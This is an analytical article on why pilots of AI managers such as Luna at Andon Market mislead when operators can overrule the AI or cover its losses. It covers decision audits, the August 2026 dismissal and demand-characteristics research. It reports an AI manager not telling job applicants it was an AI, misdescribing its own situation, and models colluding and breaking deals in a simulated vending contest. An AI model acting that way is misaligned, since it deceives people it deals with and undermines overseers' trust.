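# When people know an AI manager's authority is not real: how field results mislead

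## What it means for an AI manager's authority to be staged or backstopped

An AI manager is a computer program that runs a business, or part of one, and gives instructions to the people who work there. Since 2025 a handful of companies have tried such managers in real offices, shops and cafés. One of these managers, Luna, runs Andon Market, a small gift shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and interviewed the workers by phone. But as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), the workers' legal employer is Andon Labs, the AI safety company that built Luna, and Andon Labs guarantees their pay. The company also signed the lease and put up the $100,000 that Luna started with, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

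A worker at the counter can see that somebody at Andon Labs can cancel an absurd order from Luna, and that he'll still get paid if the shop loses money. So he may ignore Luna, humour it, or quietly fix its mistakes in ways he wouldn't with an ordinary boss. The shop's results can therefore mislead anyone who uses them to judge how well an AI can manage.

### Basic terms

An *AI agent* is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that has a goal and a set of tools, and that chooses and carries out its own steps over days or months. Luna's tools include email, a phone line, a payment card and the shop's security cameras. A *pilot* is a trial in which an AI agent runs a real business or manages real people for a limited time. The *operator* is the organisation that sets up the pilot and takes responsibility for the agent. Operators usually want a pilot to predict what will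 happen in the *target deployment*, which is the later, ordinary use of AI management.

A *backstop* is an arrangement in which the operator can reverse the agent's decisions or will bear its losses. Either protection can exist without the other. For example, an insurer covers a shopkeeper's fire losses without controlling how she runs the shop, and a licensing board can close a bar but won't cover its debts. Andon Labs provides both at Andon Market. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson has said that the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, and the money at risk is the company's own. Luna wrote "If this store fails, it's my failure" in *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's first fortnight, but the landlord would hold Andon Labs responsible.

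An agent's authority is *staged* when other people exercise the authority it supposedly has. The extreme case is a *Wizard-of-Oz study*, in which a hidden human does some or all of what participants think a machine is doing. Staging is easy to confuse with backstopping, but a pilot can have one without the other. If an operator keeps an emergency stop but doesn't use it for a year, the agent's authority is backstopped but not staged, because the agent made every decision that year. Authority is staged without a backstop when a human secretly writes all of an "AI manager's" messages in a shop whose losses nobody has promised to cover.

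### The main pilots

- Project Vend, phase one (spring 2025). For about a month an agent nicknamed Claudius, running on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, kept a small self-service shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the trial.
- Project Vend, phase two (later in 2025). Anthropic and Andon Labs gave the agent a newer Claude model and better business tools, and expanded to New York and London.
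- The Wall Street Journal's newsroom kiosk (reported in December 2025). One Claude agent ran the kiosk and another acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish among other things, and ended in what Futurism called financial ruin.
- Andon Market (from April 2026). Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August.
- The Stockholm café (spring 2026). An agent named Mona orders the supplies and baristas make the coffee; Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, collected some of its early mistakes.
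- Fortune's conference supplies (shortly before June 2026). An agent named Vendo took orders from about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters.

Andon Labs was involved in all six, so the evidence is narrow, though it may broaden soon. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform on which it runs its own businesses, so that other people could have agents run theirs too.

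Newer models have overtaken the ones in these pilots. By August 2026 Andon Labs was testing Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a simulated vending business, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The model running Luna has also changed, so anyone who compares the shop in spring and in winter is comparing two different managers. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2026, shows "Claude Fable 5.2" on the screen at the shop's counter.

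### Formal and real authority

An AI manager can have effective control over decisions even when a human has the right to overrule it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what gets decided. Suppose a restaurant owner has the right to approve the week's food order, but only her chef knows what is in the fridge and which dishes sold, so she signs whatever he gives her. She has formal authority over the order, but he has real authority. She could cross out the scallops at any time, but she knows that would probably make the order worse.

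Aghion and Tirole turn this into a small model. A superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects are any good. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each has to spend more effort to raise the odds. If the superior finds out, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average it is worth α*B* to her, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how far their interests agree. If neither finds out, they do nothing. The superior's expected payoff is therefore

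*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. The middle term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real authority, and they occur with probability (1 − *E*) · *e*.

An AI agent's real authority in a pilot can depend on how much its superior knows. As a made-up example, suppose the agent comes up with a sound proposal 80% of the time. If its superior knows enough to decide for herself in 10% of cases, the agent has real authority over 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of decisions. If she knows enough in 70% of cases, it has real authority over 24%, even though the agent is equally good and her formal rights are the same.

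There is good reason to expect a gap of this kind between a pilot and its target deployment. A pilot's operator typically has one shop to watch, engineers who built the agent, and a research interest in everything it does. A retail chain with five hundred AI-run shops would more likely have a few people glancing at dashboards. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, and the chain would face plenty of both. On the numbers above, an agent that looked safe and sensible under close watch could end up with about three times as much real authority without anyone changing a rule.

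The distinction also weakens a common complaint about these pilots. An SFGate reporter who visited Andon Market, quoted on Slashdot, objected that Luna still needs humans to "rubber stamp" its decisions. If the humans simply approve whatever Luna proposes, Luna has the real authority. Its authority starts to look staged when the humans read the proposals, know more than Luna does, and sometimes refuse.

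In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior exercises her power by choosing among projects at the end. An operator can also step in at the beginning, by asking the agent a pointed question and then leaving the answer to the agent. The model omits this kind of intervention, which matters a good deal in pilots. Formally, the agent made the decision, but that doesn't show whether it would ever have raised the matter on its own, which is often the more important question for a manager.

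### What the participants know

Workers, customers, suppliers and officials all take part in a pilot, whether or not they agreed to. A participant may know any of the following:

- that the manager is an AI;
- that the business is an experiment;
- that a human can overrule the manager, or will pay for its mistakes.

People can know one of these three things without knowing the others. The Next Web reports that Luna did not always tell job applicants it was an AI unless they asked, and that it offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. An applicant could have finished the call knowing none of the three. A supplier who gets one of Mona's emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" might assume it came from a disorganised café owner. A customer at Andon Market can read on the counter screen that Luna is an AI and still not know who pays the wages. The shop's employees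 are in the best position to know all three, since their contracts are with Andon Labs.

Workers' knowledge that their manager is an AI is worth separating from their knowledge that they are in an experiment, because only the first would presumably carry over to an ordinary AI-run shop. If knowing that the manager is an AI makes workers less willing to take orders, that effect is real and belongs in the result. Psychologists use the term *demand characteristics* for cues that tell participants what a study is about and so change how they act. An ordinary shop has no study to guess at, so knowledge of the experiment should disappear, along with its effects.

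Workers' knowledge of a backstop will partly remain after a pilot ends. Staff in any chain store know that head office can overrule the branch manager, and a company that puts an AI in charge of a branch will still be the company that pays them. A pilot with a backstop can therefore predict behaviour well if the target deployment has a similar one. It misleads when its backstop is closer, quicker or more generous than the later one will be. Workers respond to the backstop they believe exists, so one who wrongly thinks that a human reads every message will behave as if that were true.

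### What a pilot's result is made of

A pilot's result, whether a profit, a staff dispute or a bankruptcy, depends on the agent's skill, the behaviour of the people around it and the help humans give it. When Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, the staff pointed out the problem. The café's accounts will not show how much of a good week came from Mona and how much from the baristas. An *intervention log*, which records every time a human prompted, corrected, blocked or rescued the agent, would at least show the human help.

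People still tend to report the result as a measure of the agent's skill alone. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) credits Mona with "full operational authority" over the café. Petersson told Fortune that agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker. People report bad results this way too. Anthropic put the findings of Project Vend's first phase under the heading "Claude's performance review" and concluded that it would not hire Claudius, although it conceded in the same article that the shop's customers, its own employees, were "not entirely typical".

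The resulting bias can run in either direction. Luna's best-known act as a manager is the dismissal of a worker in August 2026. Andon Labs announced it as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) recounts that the company also wrote that Luna "needed a nudge" to reach the decision. A reader who takes the dismissal as evidence that Luna can deal with a failing employee unaided therefore overestimates it. The *novelty effect*, a temporary change in behaviour caused by the newness of an arrangement, can also make an agent look better than it is, since curious visitors buy things.

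Vendo's case probably went the other way. Lichtenberg writes that Fortune's journalists "immediately tried to break it". They asked for firearms and edible insects, and one of them forged a letter on hotel letterhead to get a request through. Vendo refused all of these requests. But it also lost track of several orders while handling dozens of simultaneous requests, then bought everything in a rush the night before the conference. An office that just wanted its supplies would likely have sent fewer and more reasonable requests, and the same agent might have handled them. There's no reason to think errors in opposite directions cancel out, within one pilot or across several.

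A test can get closer to measuring skill alone by leaving people out. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a simulated year, with the score averaged over five runs. The agent has no barista to rescue it or journalist to tease it. But the test also leaves out most of a manager's job, which is getting other people to do things, so it can't replace a pilot.

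Another reason to separate the model's skill from customers' behavior is that findings about the two go out of date at different rates. A measurement of Claude Sonnet 3.7's skill at shopkeeping was out of date within months. The way customers behave when they know the shopkeeper is an experiment should change much more slowly, so the 2025 pilots may still be worth reading on that subject.

### Pilots as field experiments

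Economists have long faced a version of this problem. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, sorted experiments by how close they come to ordinary life. The furthest from it is the conventional laboratory experiment, in which students do an abstract task under the experimenter's rules. An *artefactual* field experiment keeps the abstract task but recruits people from the field in question, such as professional traders. A *framed* field experiment adds real goods, tasks or stakes, but participants still know they are in an experiment. In a *natural* field experiment, people do what they would normally do in their ordinary setting and do not know that anyone is studying them.

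The teaching text *Types of experiments* gives an example of a framed field experiment that bears on the pilots. At a sportscard show, List gave people a mug or a chocolate bar and offered to swap it for the other. Inexperienced consumers tended to keep whatever they had been given, as prospect theory predicts, while people with long market experience behaved as standard economics predicts. The goods and the offer were the same, so the result depended on who took part. This is a reason to be cautious about results from any shop whose customers all work for an AI company.

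Harrison and List name six factors that determine how "field" an experiment is: the subject pool, the information that subjects bring, the commodity, the task or trading rules, the stakes, and the environment. Andon Market sells real candles on a real shopping street, so it scores very well on commodity and environment. It scores badly on information and stakes, at least for the staff, who know about the experiment and have guaranteed pay. For them the pilot is a framed field experiment. For a supplier who has never heard of Andon Labs and gets an order by email, it is close to a natural field experiment. Customers fall somewhere in between, depending on what they have read. A single profit figure combines the effects of all three groups' behavior.

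Calling this an experiment is generous, because there is only one shop and nothing to compare it to. Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to about $60,000 by September 2026, but we can't tell whether a human manager with the same lease and starting money would have lost less or more.

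## Finding out who really decided: the Andon Market store

Anyone judging a pilot first has to find out which decisions the agent actually made. The statement "Luna runs the shop" is too coarse to check, because a shop involves many kinds of decision and Andon Labs gave Luna more control over some than over others. A *decision audit* splits the business into types of decision, such as pricing or hiring, and asks four questions about each:

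- Who proposed it?
- Who could veto it?
- Who carried it out?
- Who bore the loss if it went wrong?

Whoever can veto a decision has formal authority over it. Real authority depends on who made the proposal and whether the person with the veto knew enough to use it. Asking who bore the loss identifies one half of the backstop. Who carried the decision out also matters, because that person can delay, soften or quietly drop it.

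It often helps to ask separately who raised a matter and who settled it. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it kept reordering bottled water until Leah Stamm, who handles finances at Andon Labs, asked it to consider whether the shop needed any. Luna realised the shop had tap water and cancelled the order. The accounts would show a saving made by Luna, but Luna might still be buying water if Stamm had said nothing.

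### Evidence about who decided

An intervention log is the best evidence for an audit. In April 2026, a commenter on the forum Hacker News asked for logs of the human and AI decisions at Andon Market. Luna replied that in one week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals, and changes to the staff schedule, and that no human had approved any of these first.

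This is useful, but Luna is a language model and can be wrong about its own circumstances. Luna told Sherwood News that a staff union would bargain with Luna itself, as the shop's owner, but said in the same interview that Andon Labs owns the shop outright. Its voice system had also said it would call the reporter back, although Luna can't make outgoing calls.

Mistakes can be more reliable evidence than testimony, since an absurd order that goes through suggests that nobody was checking orders in advance. According to The Next Web, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus 999 on the shop floor. Luna also had enough control over sales that the shop couldn't make one without it. The same article says that when two doctors tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline, the worker on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised staff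 to accept payment.

### The audit of Andon Market

| Decision | Who proposed it | Who could veto it | Who carried it out | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year lease | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| $100,000 budget | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Everyday spending on the company card | Luna | Andon Labs, usually afterwards | Luna | Andon Labs |
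| Large purchases, policy changes, new opening hours | Luna | Andon Labs, in advance | Luna and staff | Andon Labs |
| Stock and prices | Luna | Andon Labs, usually afterwards | Luna and staff | Andon Labs |
| Hiring | Luna | Andon Labs, as legal employer | Luna advertised, interviewed and made offers | Andon Labs |
| Wages | Luna negotiated them | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Dismissal | Andon Labs raised it, Luna recommended it | Andon Labs | A human | The worker, mainly |

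Press descriptions of Luna's powers tend to be broader than this. The newsletter Sources, in *What happens when AI runs a store*, reported that Luna had authority over "every meaningful decision about the store", including its hours. Luna told Sherwood News that it seeks approval from "the board", a few people at Andon Labs, for changes in opening hours, big capital spending and shifts in policy. Both accounts could be accurate, since Luna may have set the original hours freely and needed approval only to change them. But someone who read only the first account would not learn that Andon Labs can veto some of Luna's decisions.

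The shop also overstates Luna's position. Andon Market's home page advertises an "AI-owned boutique" and attributes a motto to "Luna, Owner". *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026), a local television report, carried a caption that humans work for Luna. Legally, they work for Andon Labs, which also owns the shop.

The Next Web errs in the other direction when it claims that every important decision has followed a human prompt. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and first staff after one general instruction to open a shop and make a profit, much like the instruction a newly hired human manager would get. Luna also turned down computer science students who applied out of curiosity, citing their lack of retail experience, and there is no sign that anyone told it to.

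Some of Luna's independence comes from coaching. Luna told Sherwood News that it had been too cautious about prices and stock early on, until Stamm told it to do the analysis, decide and stop deferring everything. A retailer that installed the same model without someone like Stamm to coach it might get a more timid manager. The table can't show this coaching, because a conversation about how to decide isn't a decision about stock or prices. An intervention log should therefore include general advice as well as vetoes.

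### Staff numbers and money

Reports disagree about how many people Luna managed. Lichtenberg wrote in June 2026 that Luna had hired two full-time workers, and Sources also counted two in April. Pirate Wires counted three before the August dismissal, including a part-timer who had been there from the start. The simplest explanation is that the lower counts omit part-time staff. Even with three employees, one unusually unreliable worker could dominate what the pilot shows about Luna as a boss.

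The reports on money are harder to reconcile. Luna started with $100,000 and had spent about $13,000 by late April, according to Sources. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which draws on TIME magazine's reporting, put the balance at $61,200 in August. The balance was about $60,000 when SFGate's reporter visited in September. The counter screen in KQED's December photograph shows an unlabeled button with the number $26,247.21, which may be the remaining cash.

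These are cash balances, and a fall in cash can differ a lot from a loss. Ynet calls the drop to $61,200 a loss of nearly $40,000, but some of that money presumably went on fittings and on stock the shop could still sell.

It's also unclear which bills Luna's budget covers. The shop's home page lists 56 opening hours a week. One worker on San Francisco's minimum wage, a little over $19 an hour, would cost about $19,000 over the roughly 18 weeks to mid-August. That is half of the fall in the balance, and rent on Union Street would probably account for the rest. So either the shop sold enough to pay for its stock and other bills, which would be respectable for a new shop, or Andon Labs was paying some of the bills from another account, in which case Luna's results were worse than the balance suggests.

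The reports agree that the shop has not made a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April that Luna predicted a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. The shop's lead attendant told Axios, in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), "We're not pushing sales." If the owner doesn't expect a profit and the staff aren't trying to make one, the lack of profit is weak evidence about Luna. Petersson still blamed the losses on Luna's leniency and lack of business intuition, according to Ynet. He may be right, but he chose to fund the shop even though he expected it to lose money under Luna.

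### The August 2026 dismissal, step by step

Andon Labs published its account of the dismissal on 14 August 2026, and most of the press coverage draws on it. No single report has the whole sequence, but together they give the following:

1. Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring the worker, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised a report by The Decoder. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reported.
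2. Luna lost track of the handbook. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of the 17 and let the other 11 pass. It gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual action.
3. Someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, and then to think about whether the worker was "really the right fit".
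4. Luna recommended a formal warning.
5. The Andon Labs staff member told Luna that the worker had already had warnings, and prompted it further. Luna then recommended dismissal. This step and the previous one appear in Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, and Ynet also mentions that Luna at first proposed a warning.
6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and accepted it.
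7. Luna advised that the news should come in a conversation, and a human told the worker.
8. Luna recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview appointment. Andon Labs thought this choice a bit hasty, according to Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*.

The reports conflict on who dismissed the employee and which model Luna was running on. Barmann writes that Luna went through the process of "terminating the employee and informing them", whereas Pirate Wires, The Next Web and TechFeed all say humans carried out the dismissal. Luna probably planned the steps and a person had the conversation. The Next Web names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This difference matters to anyone using the episode as evidence about a particular model.

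Unless Luna had excused most of the late arrivals, the worker had certainly been late often enough for a written warning under Luna's policy, which required three late arrivals within 30 days. The shop had been open for at most four and a half months, which fits inside five 30-day periods. The worker had been late 17 times, so at least one of those periods must have included four or more late arrivals.

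It's less clear how much the prompts contributed. They may only have reminded Luna of the policy it had written and the warnings it had given, in which case a model with a better memory might have dismissed the worker unaided. But Luna had also recorded six late arrivals and arranged training, so it had reason to act even without a written policy.

The prompts may also have steered Luna towards an answer. An owner who asks whether somebody is "really the right fit" hints at their own view, and language models tend to agree with the people prompting them. Luna's first recommendation was also the milder one. A cleaner test would have given Luna the handbook and the attendance record and asked it to review all the staff, without singling anyone out.

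Either way, Andon Labs had most of the real authority over this decision. Its staff member knew about the lateness, the policy and the earlier warnings, while Luna had lost track of the policy and had to be told about the warnings. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who is that well informed makes the choice herself. Luna had most of the real authority over the toilet seat covers, since it placed the order and nobody at Andon Labs seems to have looked at it. Luna's authority was therefore largely staged over dismissing someone, and backstopped but real over buying stock.

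Ynet reports that Andon Labs' managers intervene only if the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision. But they also intervened when Luna tolerated a late employee, which was neither illegal nor unethical. An audit should therefore treat the operator's stated policy as a starting point and rely on what the operator did.

The episode does show that Luna was willing to recommend a dismissal when someone raised the question and gave it the records. Andon Labs wrote that it hadn't been sure current models would do even that, and it later replayed the case with other models to check.

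### Headlines and what happened

TIME broke the story in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). In the Star's headline, too, the AI manager fired the employee. Ordinarily, a manager who fires someone notices a problem, decides that the person should go, gets any necessary approval and tells them. Luna recommended the firing, but humans prompted the recommendation, approved it and told the employee.

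Andon Labs admitted in its post that "we had to remind her to act". The Star quoted the admission a few paragraphs below its headline, and The Next Web put the reminder in its headline. A careful reader could therefore have worked out most of the sequence within a week, although several of the longer reports omit that Luna first proposed only a warning.

The short version can still mislead researchers once it enters a database. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from the news. Its entry, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that attributes the firing to the AI and omits the prompts and the human review. The title adds that the firing led to financial losses, which no other report supports. A researcher using such entries to count dismissals by AI managers would include a decision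 that humans started and finished.

### The case that a backstop is realistic

In a typical retail chain, a branch manager also needs approval from human resources to dismiss someone, and head office pays the wages and covers the branch's losses. One could therefore object that Andon Labs' review made its pilot more realistic than one without any backstop. There are legal and commercial reasons to think that some form of this arrangement would survive at an ordinary employer, although The Next Web doubts that it would.

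The EU's Platform Work Directive has the strictest rule, requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The platform must also give written reasons and answer a worker's request for a review within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, so a shop like Andon Market would normally fall outside it.

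Other EU rules go further. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. This right covers the baristas who work under Mona in Stockholm. The EU AI Act classifies systems that help decide on promotion or dismissal as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand, override and stop them, and employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act would still let software propose a dismissal if a capable person oversaw it.

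California came close to a similar rule in 2025, when its legislature passed SB 7, a "No Robo Bosses" bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a new version, SB 947, in 2026. Andon Labs was therefore not following such a law when it reviewed Luna's recommendation in August.

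The state's privacy regulator has separate rules that take effect in January 2027. Larger businesses that let technology make significant decisions about workers without human involvement will have to notify those workers and, in many cases, let them opt out. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so someone who clicks "approve" on everything wouldn't qualify.

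Employers also have reason to keep a reviewer where no law requires one, because workers can sue. *From Hire to Fire*, a post from the University of Miami's business law review, warns that dismissals by AI can lead to wrongful termination claims. It also describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man over forty applied for more than a hundred jobs through one company's software and was rejected every time. A court let his discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of similar applicants across the country. After a case like that, many companies will want a human name on each dismissal.

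The objection therefore shows that human review alone is not a reason to throw out the Andon Market result. But it covers only part of what Andon Labs did. The laws concern the end of the process, when a system has produced a decision and a person has to take it or check it. None of them requires anyone to notice that an AI manager is ignoring an employee's lateness and point it to its own handbook. A chain might employ people to do that, but that would be an expensive business choice.

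The quality of the review could also differ. Andon Labs has a team of ten, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of its start-up investor, Y Combinator, and the team was watching about three employees. A reviewer with fifty recommendations to clear in a morning might formally comply with the law but still leave most of the real authority with the software.

### Comparing the audit with a target deployment

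Whether Andon Labs' involvement spoils the result depends on what the result is meant to predict. Andon Labs gives its own answer in its Y Combinator profile, which describes the goal as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". In an organization like that, nearly everything humans did in the August dismissal would be missing.

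Other people will be interested in other deployments. *Your manager might be asking AI* (Gilman, 2025) describes human managers who consult AI on whether to fire someone, which was already happening a year before Luna's case. The table compares the August dismissal with that practice and two other possible deployments.

| Step | Andon Market | Human manager who consults a chatbot | Delivery platform under the EU directive | Company with no humans in the loop |
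|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the problem and raises it | Human | Human | Usually software | AI |
| Recommends dismissal | AI, after prompting | AI, after prompting | Usually software | AI |
| Makes the final decision | Human | Human | Human, by law | AI |
| Tells the worker | Human | Human | The platform, with written reasons | AI |

On these four steps, the event that made news as the first firing by an AI boss matches a human manager asking a chatbot for advice. One difference is that Luna had written the attendance rule and supervised the worker for months, while a chatbot would know only what the manager typed in. The case still offers some evidence of what happens when managers ask AI about dismissals, particularly in how Luna's advice became firmer under further prompting. For the delivery platform, the case is useful for understanding the human decision at the end but provides little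 evidence about whether software would flag the right people. For a company with no humans in the loop, the most relevant evidence comes from before Andon Labs intervened, when a worker repeatedly arrived late and Luna did little about it.

Each type of decision needs its own comparison. Luna bought stock for months with little advance checking, and many companies would plausibly give an AI buyer similar freedom below some spending limit. The shop's purchasing record may therefore predict a good deal about those companies, even though its one dismissal predicts little about AI managers who act alone.

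An operator should name its target deployment before the pilot starts. If it waits for the results, it can call the same human help normal head-office work if the agent does well, or interference if the agent does badly.

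## Finding out what the participants believed

Suppose Luna tells two workers to put 999 toilet seat covers on the shop floor, and both do it. One thinks Luna could fire him for refusing. The other thinks the whole shop is an experiment, finds the order funny, and is sure nobody will hold him responsible. A decision audit would record the same thing for both. But a retailer that wants to know how its own staff would treat an AI manager can learn much more from the first worker, so somebody has to find out what each believed.

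None of the operators of the six pilots appears to have published a systematic account of what participants believed. Psychologists have studied the same problem in laboratories since the 1950s. They have found that participants' beliefs can change results a lot, and that it is surprisingly hard to get people to report those beliefs accurately.

### Pointless and dangerous requests

Martin Orne, the psychiatrist who coined the term "demand characteristics", wanted to know whether hypnosis gives one person unusual control over another. To test this, he needed a task so pointless that people who weren't hypnotised would refuse to do it. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes how he failed to find one. Participants were given about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took away their watches and said he would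 return eventually. After five and a half hours they were still working, and the experimenter gave up. In a later version, participants picked up a card after finishing each sheet, and every card told them to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They carried on for several hours. Afterwards they said it must have been an endurance test or something similar.

Orne's team also asked some casual acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, asked them to do five push-ups. The acquaintances typically replied "Why?", whereas people who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment typically replied "Where?" to the same request.

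Orne used only three or four people per group and called this work highly informal, so it is weak evidence of how common such compliance is. He thought participants complied because they wanted the study to succeed, so they tried to work out its purpose and then behaved in a way that helped.

A worker who thinks of Andon Market as an experiment may carry out a silly order from Luna because he assumes that someone at Andon Labs wants to see what happens. He would have asked an ordinary manager to explain the same order. The fact that a pilot's staff rarely refuse instructions is therefore weak evidence that they accept the AI's authority.

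In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) went further and made requests that looked dangerous. At the University of Sydney, they asked students to pick up a venomous snake, to take a coin out of concentrated nitric acid with their bare fingers, and to throw the acid in an assistant's face. A sheet of glass that the students couldn't see came down in front of the snake. The students washed their hands immediately after touching the acid, and the experimenter swapped the acid for a harmless coloured liquid before they threw it.

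| Group | How the experimenter asked | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Six hypnotised students | As if he expected them to comply | Five attempted everything; the sixth got upset at a harmless lizard and stopped |
| Six students pretending to be hypnotised | The same way, without knowing who was pretending | All six attempted everything |
| Six ordinary students | As if he expected them to comply | Five attempted both acid tasks, but two of those five refused the snake |
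| Six other ordinary students | As if he expected them to refuse | Three attempted the snake; one attempted the acid tasks |
| Academic colleagues, outside any experiment | Much as in the row above, but informally | All refused, even the coin |

Most of the students who complied said they had felt safe. They assumed that somebody had removed the snake's venom, that the acid wasn't acid, or that the assistant would duck, because responsible scientists wouldn't let anyone come to harm. They were in fact safe, although hardly any of them had noticed the glass.

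Workers under a backstopped manager may reason in the same way. If Luna told a worker to leave the back door unlocked for a night delivery, he might assume that Andon Labs had thought about burglars. In Sydney, somebody had installed the glass, but in a shop nobody may be checking for the agent's mistakes, because the operator and the staff are each relying on the other to catch them.

Visible safeguards can also change how people react. In the early 1960s, psychologists were reporting hallucinations and other strange effects in people who spent hours or days cut off from sights and sounds. Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested how much of this came from the precautions around such studies. Their participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with water, a sandwich and some optional sums. One group first gave a medical history, signed a release form, saw a tray of emergency drugs, and got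 a red "panic button" that would release them at once. A control group of ten spent the same time in the same room without the button, after being told that they were only controls. Orne reports that 13 of 14 measures differed in the direction he had predicted, six significantly at the 10% level. Across all the measures together, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries.

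An operator who gives staff a waiver, a hotline and an emergency stop implies that the AI manager might do something alarming. Staff may then report more stress, or more trouble with the manager, than they would in an ordinary AI-run shop, which would make the manager look worse than it is.

What participants think a result would reveal about them also matters. *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (Orne, 1969) describes a lie-detector study that Orne ran with Gustafson. They told some students that only psychopaths and habitual liars can beat the machine, and told others that intelligent, mature people can. After a first trial, they told a random half of each group that the machine had caught them. On the second trial, the students who had got the result they wanted became harder to detect, and the disappointed ones became easier. The same feedback had opposite effects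 depending on what the student had hoped for. Workers in a pilot also have hopes. One may want Luna to succeed because he enjoys being part of something new, while another may fear that her success will put shop workers out of work.

### Whether Milgram's participants believed in the shocks

The most closely studied case of this problem is Stanley Milgram's research on obedience at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping to study how punishment affects memory. Each volunteer read questions to a "learner" and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the shocks in 15-volt steps up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, the learner complained about his heart, screamed, and fell silent after 345 volts, while an experimenter calmly told the volunteer to continue. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience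 Studies* (Russell, 2024) reports that 65% of the volunteers continued to the end.

Milgram concluded that most people will hurt a stranger if an authority tells them to. This follows only if the volunteers believed they were hurting someone. Orne and Holland (1968), in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions*, argued that most of them probably didn't. The scientist calmly took notes while a man screamed about his heart, which gave the volunteers good reason to suspect a trick. Orne and Holland compared them to an audience member who releases a stage magician's guillotine. He may laugh nervously, but he does it because he knows the person underneath will be fine.

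Orne and Holland also reinterpreted one of Milgram's main findings. Obedience fell from 66% when the learner was out of sight and only banged on the wall to 40% when he was close by, and to 30% when the volunteer had to hold the learner's hand in place. Milgram thought distance made it easier to put the victim out of mind. Orne and Holland thought a good actor is more convincing at close range. The percentages fit both explanations.

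Holland had tried to settle it in 1967 by repeating Milgram's procedure and questioning people carefully afterwards. Three-quarters said they hadn't really believed the setup. He also told one extra group beforehand that something about the study would be "fishy", and told another that the real shocks were a tenth of the strength shown on the machine. Both groups obeyed about as much as the standard one and looked about as distressed. An experimenter who didn't know which group each person was in couldn't tell the groups apart.

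Holland's result shows that neither obedience nor visible distress is a reliable sign of belief. It doesn't show that belief makes no difference, because most people in his standard group were already sceptical, so the extra warnings could do little to reduce belief further. The group with the weaker shocks also had some reason to be uneasy, since a tenth of 450 volts is 45 volts, and Orne and Holland call the sample shock labelled 45 volts "extremely uncomfortable".

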